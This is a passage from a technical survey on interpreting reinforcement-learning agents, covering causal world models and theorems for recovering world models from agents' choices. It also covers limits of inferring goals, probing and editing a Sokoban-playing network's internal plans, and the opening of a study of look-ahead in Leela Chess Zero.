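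A direct test would be to give the generated state to the actor and see what it chooses, but Singh and colleagues don't report doing this. Other methods search for a counterfactual, which they define as a similar state where the agent would act differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied these methods only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

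### Chains from action to reward

Even an accurate prediction doesn't show which parts of the predicted future influenced the agent's decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) builds a world model from named variables, such as the amount of money or the number of soldiers, and learns which variables affect which others.

For each pair of variables, a statistical test checks whether the first still helps predict the second at the next step when all the other variables are known. If it doesn't, the model leaves out the link between them. A neural network then learns how strongly each remaining link matters for a given action. To explain an action, the program simulates several steps ahead with the agent's policy and keeps only the paths that lead from the action to a reward. Repeating this for a rejected action gives a contrastive explanation.

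One test used a small task from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the agent earns a point for each new marine. The program explained why the agent builds supply depots by showing that they allow it to build barracks and support more marines, and that barracks produce marines. This explanation matches the rules of the game.

In a separate environment with misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the known causal links, compared with 90.0% for a version without the statistical tests. These figures measure how well the model describes the environment, not whether the links explain the agent's choices. Yu and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

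The case for faithfulness is stronger in the StarCraft task, where the agent learned its policy partly from experience simulated by the same causal model. In a lunar-landing task, the researchers fitted the model to an already trained policy, so the policy could not have learned from it. The fitted model included no causes for the lander coming to rest, and the researchers concluded that resting was not an important consideration for the agent. But an agent can pursue an outcome that is too rare in the data for a model to learn its causes.

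### When the world model is wrong

The StarCraft model also contained no link between the number of workers and the amount of money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent building too few workers during training to reveal the link. Anyone who learned the game from these explanations would learn something false. But the missing link may partly explain why the agent neglected workers, and if so, an explanation that omits the link is faithful to the agent's decision-making.

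If false predictions appeared in the rollouts that trained the policy, showing them to users can reveal why the agent acts badly. But if the world model makes the error only when a user asks a question, the explanation is wrong about both the world and the agent.

As with MuZero, such errors are especially likely when users ask about actions the agent rarely takes. Singh and colleagues add that world models in reinforcement learning tend to forget how parts of the environment work if the policy doesn't need them.

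Users may not be able to tell from the pictures that a prediction is wrong. A decoder learns to draw scenes like those in its training data, so it can turn a bad prediction into a plausible scene. Better world models make fewer such errors, but sharper pictures could make the remaining ones harder to notice.

Researchers can check whether the pictures reflect the latent states by changing those states. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* did this with two other learned world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout and Pong. Probes could recover the positions of objects from the networks' activations, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the predictions accordingly. This is evidence about how the models make predictions, but not about why an agent chose an action.

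A single rollout can also mislead when the outcome is uncertain, as on robot A's bridge route, so it helps to run several. Barker and Leonetti sampled 30 plans from each starting point in a maze with random teleporters, and the translations only roughly matched the true probabilities. The spread of the plans shows how uncertain the model is, but if the model is confidently wrong, all 30 will contain the same mistake.

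Wenninghoff says imagined futures might give users false confidence, but leaves the question to later research. In Singh and colleagues' study, people who saw the generated pictures trusted the agent more, even though they had watched it struggle in all four scenarios. Sironi and colleagues tested a deceptive explanation for SameGame, but Singh and colleagues didn't test a deliberately wrong picture, so we don't know whether their participants would have noticed one.

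## Recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour

A Dreamer agent has a built-in world model that researchers can run and decode. Model-free agents have no built-in world model, and if they predict anything, nobody knows in advance where in the network it happens. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent does reasonably well at a wide enough range of goals, we can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone.

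### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, which doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier. The agent can see its current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a list of estimates of P, one for each combination of s, a and s′.

A goal consists of simple requirements, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or eventually. The agent has to meet these requirements in order, and the number of them is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

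The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The theorem requires this bound to hold for every goal up to depth n. It also requires the agent to choose actions without randomness, but assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal workings.

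The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, at n = 11. The estimate could then be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, which makes it nearly useless. At n = 101 the bound falls to about 0.07. A much worse agent, with δ = 0.9, would have to meet its weaker standard up to n = 901 to match that smaller bound.

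Rare events are harder to recover. For an event with probability P = 0.01, the error bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions while treating some rare events as impossible.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof works by giving an algorithm that extracts the probabilities. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and we want to recover this number from an agent's choices. In slightly simplified form, the algorithm works like this:

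1. Choose a number of trials, say ten, and a threshold k.
2. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left and then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most k times. Or it can turn right and then press the button ten times, with the door opening more than k times.
3. Record whether the agent turns left or right. The alternatives are incompatible, so this first move commits it to one of them.
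4. Repeat with larger values of k until the agent turns left.
5. Subtract a half from that value of k and divide by the number of trials.

The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so all it can do is choose the likelier alternative:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
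| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal agent first turns left at k = 3, so the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25. More trials would give a finer scale.

An agent with δ = 0.1 has to make the same choices, because 38% is far less than nine-tenths of 62%. But an agent with δ = 0.4 can choose an alternative that is 60% as likely as the better one. It might already turn left at k = 2, which would give an estimate of 0.15.

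The agent doesn't have to press the button, since the algorithm uses only its first move. A goal with ten trials has depth 21, because each trial adds two demands and the first move adds one. To recover a complete model, we would repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. The agent needs to be competent only at the goals the algorithm uses, though the theorem is stated for agents that are competent at all goals up to the given depth.

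### Tests on small random worlds

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm, with a weaker guarantee, in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience and measured the average error of the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
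|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

These agents violated the theorem's main assumption. However much experience they had, they failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The algorithm still worked fairly well because the agents' average failure rate was low. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, similar to the scaling in the bound.

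However, every test agent had a built-in world model, which it used to plan. The algorithm had no access to this model, so the tests show that an agent's choices can reveal its world model. The tests didn't cover networks trained without a built-in world model, which is the case that makes the theorem interesting.

For agents with only 500 steps of experience, deeper goals barely reduced the error, probably because the agents' own models were wrong and better questioning only recovers a wrong model more precisely. For an explanation, we want to recover the agent's model even where it is wrong, as with MuZero's false predictions.

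The theorem recovers the real probabilities, because an agent that does well can't be too wrong about them. Richens and colleagues also give a version that recovers the agent's own beliefs. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model with the same bound. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

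### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem covers agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limits on any individual transition probability.

The agent can choose the best action without knowing how good it is. If a green button opens the door more often than a red one, the agent presses the green one, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability.

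The two theorems separate agents by the goals they can achieve, not by how they choose their actions, so they don't show that planning agents have world models and reactive agents don't. An agent could look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. It would be reactive, since it would predict nothing, yet the algorithm would extract an accurate world model from it. Conversely, an agent with one-step goals might predict the result of every action before choosing.

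The first theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single fixed goal, such as a high score in Breakout. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) worked out how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They assume that the observer starts with no knowledge of the environment, and that the agent sees the full state, has no memory and acts optimally for a known reward that depends on the state.

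With N states and m actions, there are mᴺ possible policies. Each is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides exactly N log₂ m bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, but describing such an environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. The policy of a single-goal agent thus reveals only part of a world model, and the result does not show what form that information takes inside the agent.

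### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem excludes agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

For agents whose choices are randomised, the algorithm works only if the failure rate δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.5, an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives, because it would pick the better one half the time, and its choices would provide no information. Below that limit, the algorithm looks for the threshold at which the agent starts to favour the other alternative. The error bound is larger for these agents, at about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101.

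The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually find the button and press it often enough, and it could achieve the goal without noticing. Its only real decision is the first move, for which it has to know how often the button works.

This depends on defining the goals by the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities we could recover in that case.

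Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take another approach to hidden states. They assume that the environment can be reset, so an investigator can recreate the same history and query the agent repeatedly. Any agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. If the investigator recreates the agent's situation only approximately, the method needs exponentially fewer samples but adds a small, bounded error.

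Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. "At most three openings in ten trials" is a long list of alternatives, one for each order in which the openings could occur. A simpler question offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With our door, one success has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row 0.34 and four failures in a row 0.24. An optimal agent would therefore prefer three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. These two choices alone imply that the door opens with a probability between about 0.28 and 0.32.

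### Testing one transition at a time

The theorem requires the same failure rate on every goal, which becomes harder to achieve as goals get deeper. If an agent's chance of meeting each part of a goal is 99% of the best agent's, its chance of completing a goal with a hundred parts is only 37% of the best agent's. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a memoryless, non-random agent is less than optimal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed level below 1 on some deep enough goal.

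They therefore test the agent on one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For δ below one half and n trials, the error of a certified estimate is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 trials, this bound is about 0.04. Its second part doesn't shrink with more trials, so the bound never falls below about 0.03. The bound of Richens and colleagues falls below about 0.03 only for very deep goals.

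To certify a transition, the program checks whether the transition's true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so an investigator must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. The method therefore checks an agent's knowledge against a trusted simulator rather than discovering what the agent believes. The certified estimates are also accurate partly because the program rejects estimates that don't match the true probabilities.

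The certificates helped predict behaviour in a 625-cell maze. When Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

### What the recovered model can explain

This method needs only the agent's choices, so an explainer could use it on an agent whose weights are secret. It also avoids a problem with probes, which may find knowledge that comes from their own training rather than from the agent.

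But the method can't show where in the network the information is stored, or whether the agent consulted it before a particular action. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning. With the lookup table, for example, we could extract a prediction that the door will probably stay shut, but it would be false to say that the agent turned left because it predicted this.

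The recovered model supports a weaker kind of explanation. It shows what an agent's choices across many goals have in common and lets us predict what the agent would do given another goal. That may be enough for some purposes, such as deciding which tasks to trust an agent with.

The method can also miss knowledge that the agent has. An agent with an accurate model may plan so badly that its choices reveal little about that model. Richens and colleagues point out that a probe might succeed in such a case.

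The method is also impractical for large environments. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If we use 100 trials and search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, each combination takes about seven questions, or 14,000 in total. A computer can handle that easily, but the number of combinations grows with the square of the number of states, and chess has far too many positions even to list. The agent must also be able to accept these unusual goals, which a chess program can't.

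### When the agent has goals of its own

The method also assumes that the agent pursues the goal it was given. Suppose our agent understands the door perfectly but dislikes turning right, and accepts a 15% chance of success to avoid it. It then turns left as early as k = 1, and the algorithm returns a probability of 0.05 that the door opens. We would mistake the agent's dislike for a false belief about the door. The same problem arose with the delivery robots, whose different beliefs and goals led to the same route.

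We could catch this by swapping the first moves, so that turning left now means "more than k openings". The agent would keep turning left until k = 5, which gives an estimate of 0.45. The gap between 0.05 and 0.45 would show that something is wrong. But if the agent likes to see doors open, it will favour "more than k" whichever way it has to turn. Both versions would then give the same inflated estimate, so we could not detect the problem by swapping the moves.

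Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as the missing member of a set of three. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and an environment, and their algorithm derives the environment from a policy and a goal.

For inverse reinforcement learning, even two aren't enough unless we also know how the agent chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for people, who often make systematic mistakes. The paper splits an agent into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors.

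They give the observer complete knowledge of the policy and the environment, so watching the agent for longer can't help. Every possible reward function still fits, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the observed policy. For example, all of these produce exactly the same behaviour:

- an agent that wants nothing, with a planner that ignores wants and outputs π
- an agent that gets a reward for whatever π does, with a planner that maximises immediate reward
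- an agent that gets a penalty for whatever π does, with a planner that minimises immediate reward

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward. All three absurd accounts are very simple by this standard, because each adds only a few lines of code to the policy. No account can be much simpler than the policy, since running its planner on its reward produces the policy.

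We can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour. If a courier hurries, we would normally say they plan well and want to deliver on time. But they might want to be late and always choose the worst action for achieving that. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the length of the program that describes the courier.

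### How much this limits explanation

One objection is that people work out each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data. One approach they consider promising starts with a planner that is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts it to fit an agent's systematic errors.

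Part of their case is also weaker for machines. They conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in great detail. For a symbolic planner, the shortest program that produces the behaviour may well be the planner and its goal, which would make the true account about as simple as the absurd ones. But the opposite account would be equally simple, so simplicity alone wouldn't identify the true one.

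People who explain a machine's decisions can use more than the machine's behaviour. They can read a symbolic planner's goal in its PDDL file. For a trained network, they usually know the reward used in training, though the network may have learned to pursue something else that happened to earn it.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues relies heavily on the assumption that an agent is competent at known goals. That assumption doesn't hold when an agent fails. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as doing well. Someone who only sees an agent get stuck in a maze therefore can't tell whether it planned badly with a correct map or well with a wrong one. To find out, they would have to locate the map inside the agent, change it and see whether the route changes too.

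## A Sokoban-playing network: reading and changing a learned plan

Two teams have done this kind of test on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Nobody gave the network a world model or a search algorithm, but the researchers found its planned routes inside it. When they changed those routes, the network followed the new ones. One team then worked out much of how the network builds a route.

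### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor, here with four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is permanently stuck, and a box in a corridor may block access to the boxes behind it. The training reward can encourage such mistakes, because it gives a point for any box that reaches a target, even if the push makes the level unsolvable.

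Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and trained it by trial and error. Its memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that both teams studied, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers mapped across the board. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and its memory carries over to the next move.

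After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent with an explicit world model. Guez and colleagues proposed judging planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time.

### Extra time and pacing

To give the network extra time, researchers show it the opening position repeatedly without letting it move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of these "thinking steps" raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%, and of hard levels from 42.8% to 49.7%.

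An earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), suggests why. Without the extra time, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in the levels it needed that time to solve.

The network also sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although every step costs 0.1 points. Half of these cycles start by about the fourth move. The 2024 study gives several reasons to think that most of them buy computing time:

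- At the start of a cycle, the plan that a probe could read from the network was less accurate than at the same point in other games (an accuracy score of 51% against 68%). It then improved about 60% faster per step than it did outside cycles.
- When the researchers trained new versions that could wait in place more cheaply than they could move, the networks replaced much of their walking with waiting. The total number of steps spent on cycles and waiting stayed about the same.
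- When the researchers made the network think for as many steps as a cycle was about to take, 82% of the cycles disappeared, according to *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024).

We would expect all of this from a planner. But a network that uses rules of thumb might also gain from extra passes, because its rules could take several passes to settle, so behaviour alone can't show whether the network is planning.

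### A three-step test for internal planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They test for this in three steps:

1. Guess what the agent's plans might consist of, and use probes to look for it in the network.
2. Watch how the plans form and change before the agent acts.
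3. Alter the plans and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

They trained their own DRC network, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. For the first step, they guessed that it plans square by square. One probe predicts which way the next box to leave a square will be pushed. Another predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto the square. Either probe can also predict that this will never happen. They got the correct labels by letting the network finish each game.

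The table gives the probes' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer with few false alarms. The scores are averaged over the five possible answers, because a probe could otherwise score well by always predicting "never". The ranges show how scores vary across the three layers. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the picture of the board instead of the network's memory.

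| What the probe could read | Player's approach direction | Box's push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Network's memory, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Picture, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network's memory, 3×3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Picture, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A single square of the picture contains very little information about where a box will go, so probes given only that square are a weak baseline. But even probes given nine squares of the picture did far worse than those given one square of the memory. The network had therefore already gathered information from across the board and stored the result at the relevant square.

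Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores its plan as a list of actions for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Probes for such a list could read a whole layer's memory but did only slightly better than probes on the picture. The plan seems to be a map of arrows that shows where each box will go but not when.

### Watching the plan change

In the second step, the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board after each pass. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once.

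In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down into a corridor and along it to the nearest target. This route couldn't work, because the box would have blocked the player from reaching the side it had to push from next. Within a few passes, the arrows showed a longer route that worked.

Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. The examples come from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see, and the arrows show that the plan changed but not why. They also measured the general trend over 1,000 games and found that, with five thinking steps, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the network went on to do.

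The arrows also contain mistakes, mostly about the player's path between pushes. The researchers think the network plans the boxes' routes first and then fills in the player's.

### Changing the plan

For the third step, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to a target. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory at squares along the short route. They also added the probe's direction for moving along the long route at the start of that route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

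| Layer changed | Player's path | Same, random directions | Box's route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Adding random directions of similar size also worked in many cases, though success rates varied widely between directions. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the network along the short route. This is most a concern for the box's route in layer 1, where the gap in success rates is smallest. Leaving out the "never" part made the changes less successful, especially for the player's path.

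Another experiment made the network play better, which is harder to explain as a disturbance. In these levels, the player starts near a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so seals a corridor with another box inside. Without thinking steps, the network failed all 200 levels. The researchers then added an arrow for the player stepping into the corridor. When they added it in layer 2, the network usually moved the first box out of the way and solved the level. The arrow marked only the player's movement, so the network must have used the player's planned path to decide where to push the first box.

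In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar changes on hard levels from a standard collection. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked. Many of the failures were pushes that would have got a box stuck. For the player's direction, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%, although the probe had predicted that direction fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.72. As in Huang and Chang's counting network, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to what the network used.

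### Path channels

A probe combines many channels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) instead inspected each of the network's 96 channels and found that many could be interpreted on their own. For example, a "box-right" channel is strongly active at the squares from which a box will be pushed right.

They call 59 of the channels path channels. Of these, 20 show box movements, 10 show player movements, and 29 combine several directions. Some are short-term, covering roughly the next 10 moves, and others are long-term, covering the moves after that, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one once the first push is over.

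Of the other 37 channels, 8 mostly mark targets and 8 pick out the next action. The researchers couldn't find a clear meaning for the remaining 21.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier and let the network recompute it from what was left:

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
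| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row rules out the possibility that the path channels matter more only because there are more of them. The other channels still contribute, so the division isn't absolute.

The researchers also edited the channels to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to take. Their score is the share of 10,000 moves on which at least one alternative action worked:

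| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Player movement, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the weakest evidence of planning, because those channels come just before the output and changing them is almost like changing the action directly. The box-movement score is better evidence that the plan guides the action. The player-movement score is low partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that pushed one.

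### How the network builds a route

Since each path channel is a map, the kernels that connect the channels can be read as rules for drawing on it. Here is a simplified version of an example from the paper, with open floor all around:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (box) | B | C |
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I (target) |

1. Kernels that read the picture detect the box and mark "down" and "right" at A. They also detect the target and mark "right" at H and "down" at F, because those pushes would put a box on I.
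2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen these pieces by one square at a time. Working forward from the box, they copy "down" from A to D and "right" from A to B. Working backward from the target, they copy "right" from H to G and "down" from F to C.
3. The pieces now form two complete routes. The box can go down from A and D, then right from G and H. Or it can go right from A and B, then down from C and F.
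4. At A, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other. "Down" is slightly stronger, so it wins and the other route fades.
5. The player-movement channels copy the winning route, shifted to where the player has to stand, and add a path to get there. The next-action channels then pick out the first move.

In the paper's example, the network settled the choice at the box on its sixth pass, before it had finished extending the route. Other kernels let a route turn, but they are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

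Suppose there is a wall at H. The network puts a negative value there, and the same plan-extension kernels carry it back along the route to G, D and A. This weakens "down" at A until "right" is stronger. The network can therefore abandon a blocked route without a separate mechanism for backtracking.

The researchers tested this in a larger maze, where the network had extended a route backward from the target until it hit a wall. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They then made the same change in 512 ordinary levels, at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a negative value. The change stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure may be because short-term channels also use negative values when directions compete.

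They also tested the competition by removing the kernels that connect "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes then stayed active.

### Why this route and not the other one?

We now know enough about the mechanism to answer contrastive questions that behaviour leaves open. In the example, a user might ask why the network pushed the box down first. Both routes take four pushes, so neither had a better expected result. The network chose "down" because the weights that let that channel reinforce itself happen to be slightly larger.

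The network also usually takes the shorter of two routes, apparently without comparing their lengths. The researchers found nothing in the path channels that records length or the cost of each step. Kernels extend a route by one square at a time, so the pieces of a short route usually meet first, and the network tends to take the route that connects first.

They tested this by inserting two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but chose the shorter one when it needed two more squares and the longer one needed three. "It took this route because it was shorter" would therefore be a plausible but unfaithful explanation of most games.

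### Larger boards and other networks

If the network builds routes this way, stronger kernels should help it build longer ones. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, and its planned route faded after 10 to 15 squares on a 40×40 maze. The researchers replaced its final stage, which only accepts 10×10 boards, with a small probe that reads off the next action. When they also multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2, it solved the maze. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that works, but the more detailed appendix gives 1.2.

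The result fits the proposed mechanism, but it can't be attributed specifically to the plan-extension kernels, because the change also affected many other weights. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels was less effective.

The researchers also examined four more networks with the same design, each trained from a different random start. Using a program to label the channels, they found 28 to 36 movement channels in each network. All four had short-term and long-term channels and similar plan-extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The counts are approximate because the program's labels only partly matched the hand-made ones for the original network.

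Even in the original network, much remains unexplained. Many individual kernels don't match the ideal pattern, which shows most clearly when kernels are averaged. The researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and a map of arrows wouldn't show this. Moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Does the network search?

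In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans, predicting the value of each and choosing the best. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none.

The 2025 study found that the network represents rival routes at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them. It also found part of a world model, since the plan-extension kernels encode where a box ends up after each push and the negative values mark impossible pushes. In a talk about the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal. They are more cautious about how it evaluates its plans, and say they can identify "sort of a value function".

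That caution seems right. The network forms possible routes and drops those that run into walls, so it plans in the sense used here. But a route's strength depends largely on how its pieces connect and, unlike the values in MuZero's tree, isn't an estimate of future reward. The mechanism explains how a wall removes a route, but it doesn't yet explain a result from Bush and colleagues, in which the network recognised that a box in the corridor would block the player.

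### Why this network was readable

Sokoban suits this kind of research unusually well. The whole board is visible and nothing happens by chance, so each plan has only one possible outcome. A push moves a box one square, which is also as far as a kernel reaches in one step. Games are short, so researchers can easily label every square with what later happened there.

The network's design helped too. Its memory keeps the layout of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan about a particular square. The network is also small, with about 1.28 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

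Bush and colleagues say their method assumed that the network stores facts about a square at that square and that a simple probe can read them. They expect the first assumption to fail for many other agents, such as those that control simulated robots using networks with no spatial layout. They found preliminary evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without memory, and of similar plan information in a DRC network that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, but both networks also process a grid square by square. Chess networks and language models, the subjects of the next two sections, are harder to read because one chess move can affect distant squares and text has no board.

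The method also depends on a good guess about what to probe for. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI agents could make such guesses. They gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans. The agents had no access to the web or to the findings of Bush and colleagues. On average, the group recovered 75.8% of that study's 11 main findings. It did best on the probing results and less well on the interventions, and it missed that the network plans from both ends. The models' training data may have included the published study, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings. Those systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start, which left them with little to watch or change later.

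## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead that is found and then overridden

The Sokoban network mostly acts on its plan. Researchers have also found calculations about future moves in Leela Chess Zero, a chess network, but in thousands of positions it favours the winning move partway through its calculation and then plays a different one.

Leela is a chess engine built like AlphaZero, with a neural network that guides a tree search. The studies below mostly leave out the search and examine the network's policy, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network, in a single pass. The policy is still strong, and a bot that used a slightly smaller version of it reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far above those of most amateurs.

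Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each word or piece of a word, and updates these lists in 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It then scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. If the network stores future moves in the same way, researchers know which squares to examine.

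### Signs of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this idea on chess puzzles that each have one winning move and a known best line of play. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those where a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves in that line more than a 10% chance, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least a 50% chance, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

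In one of them, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. These are the first, second and third moves, counting each player's turn as one. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, the information it stores at h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece will land there until the third move.

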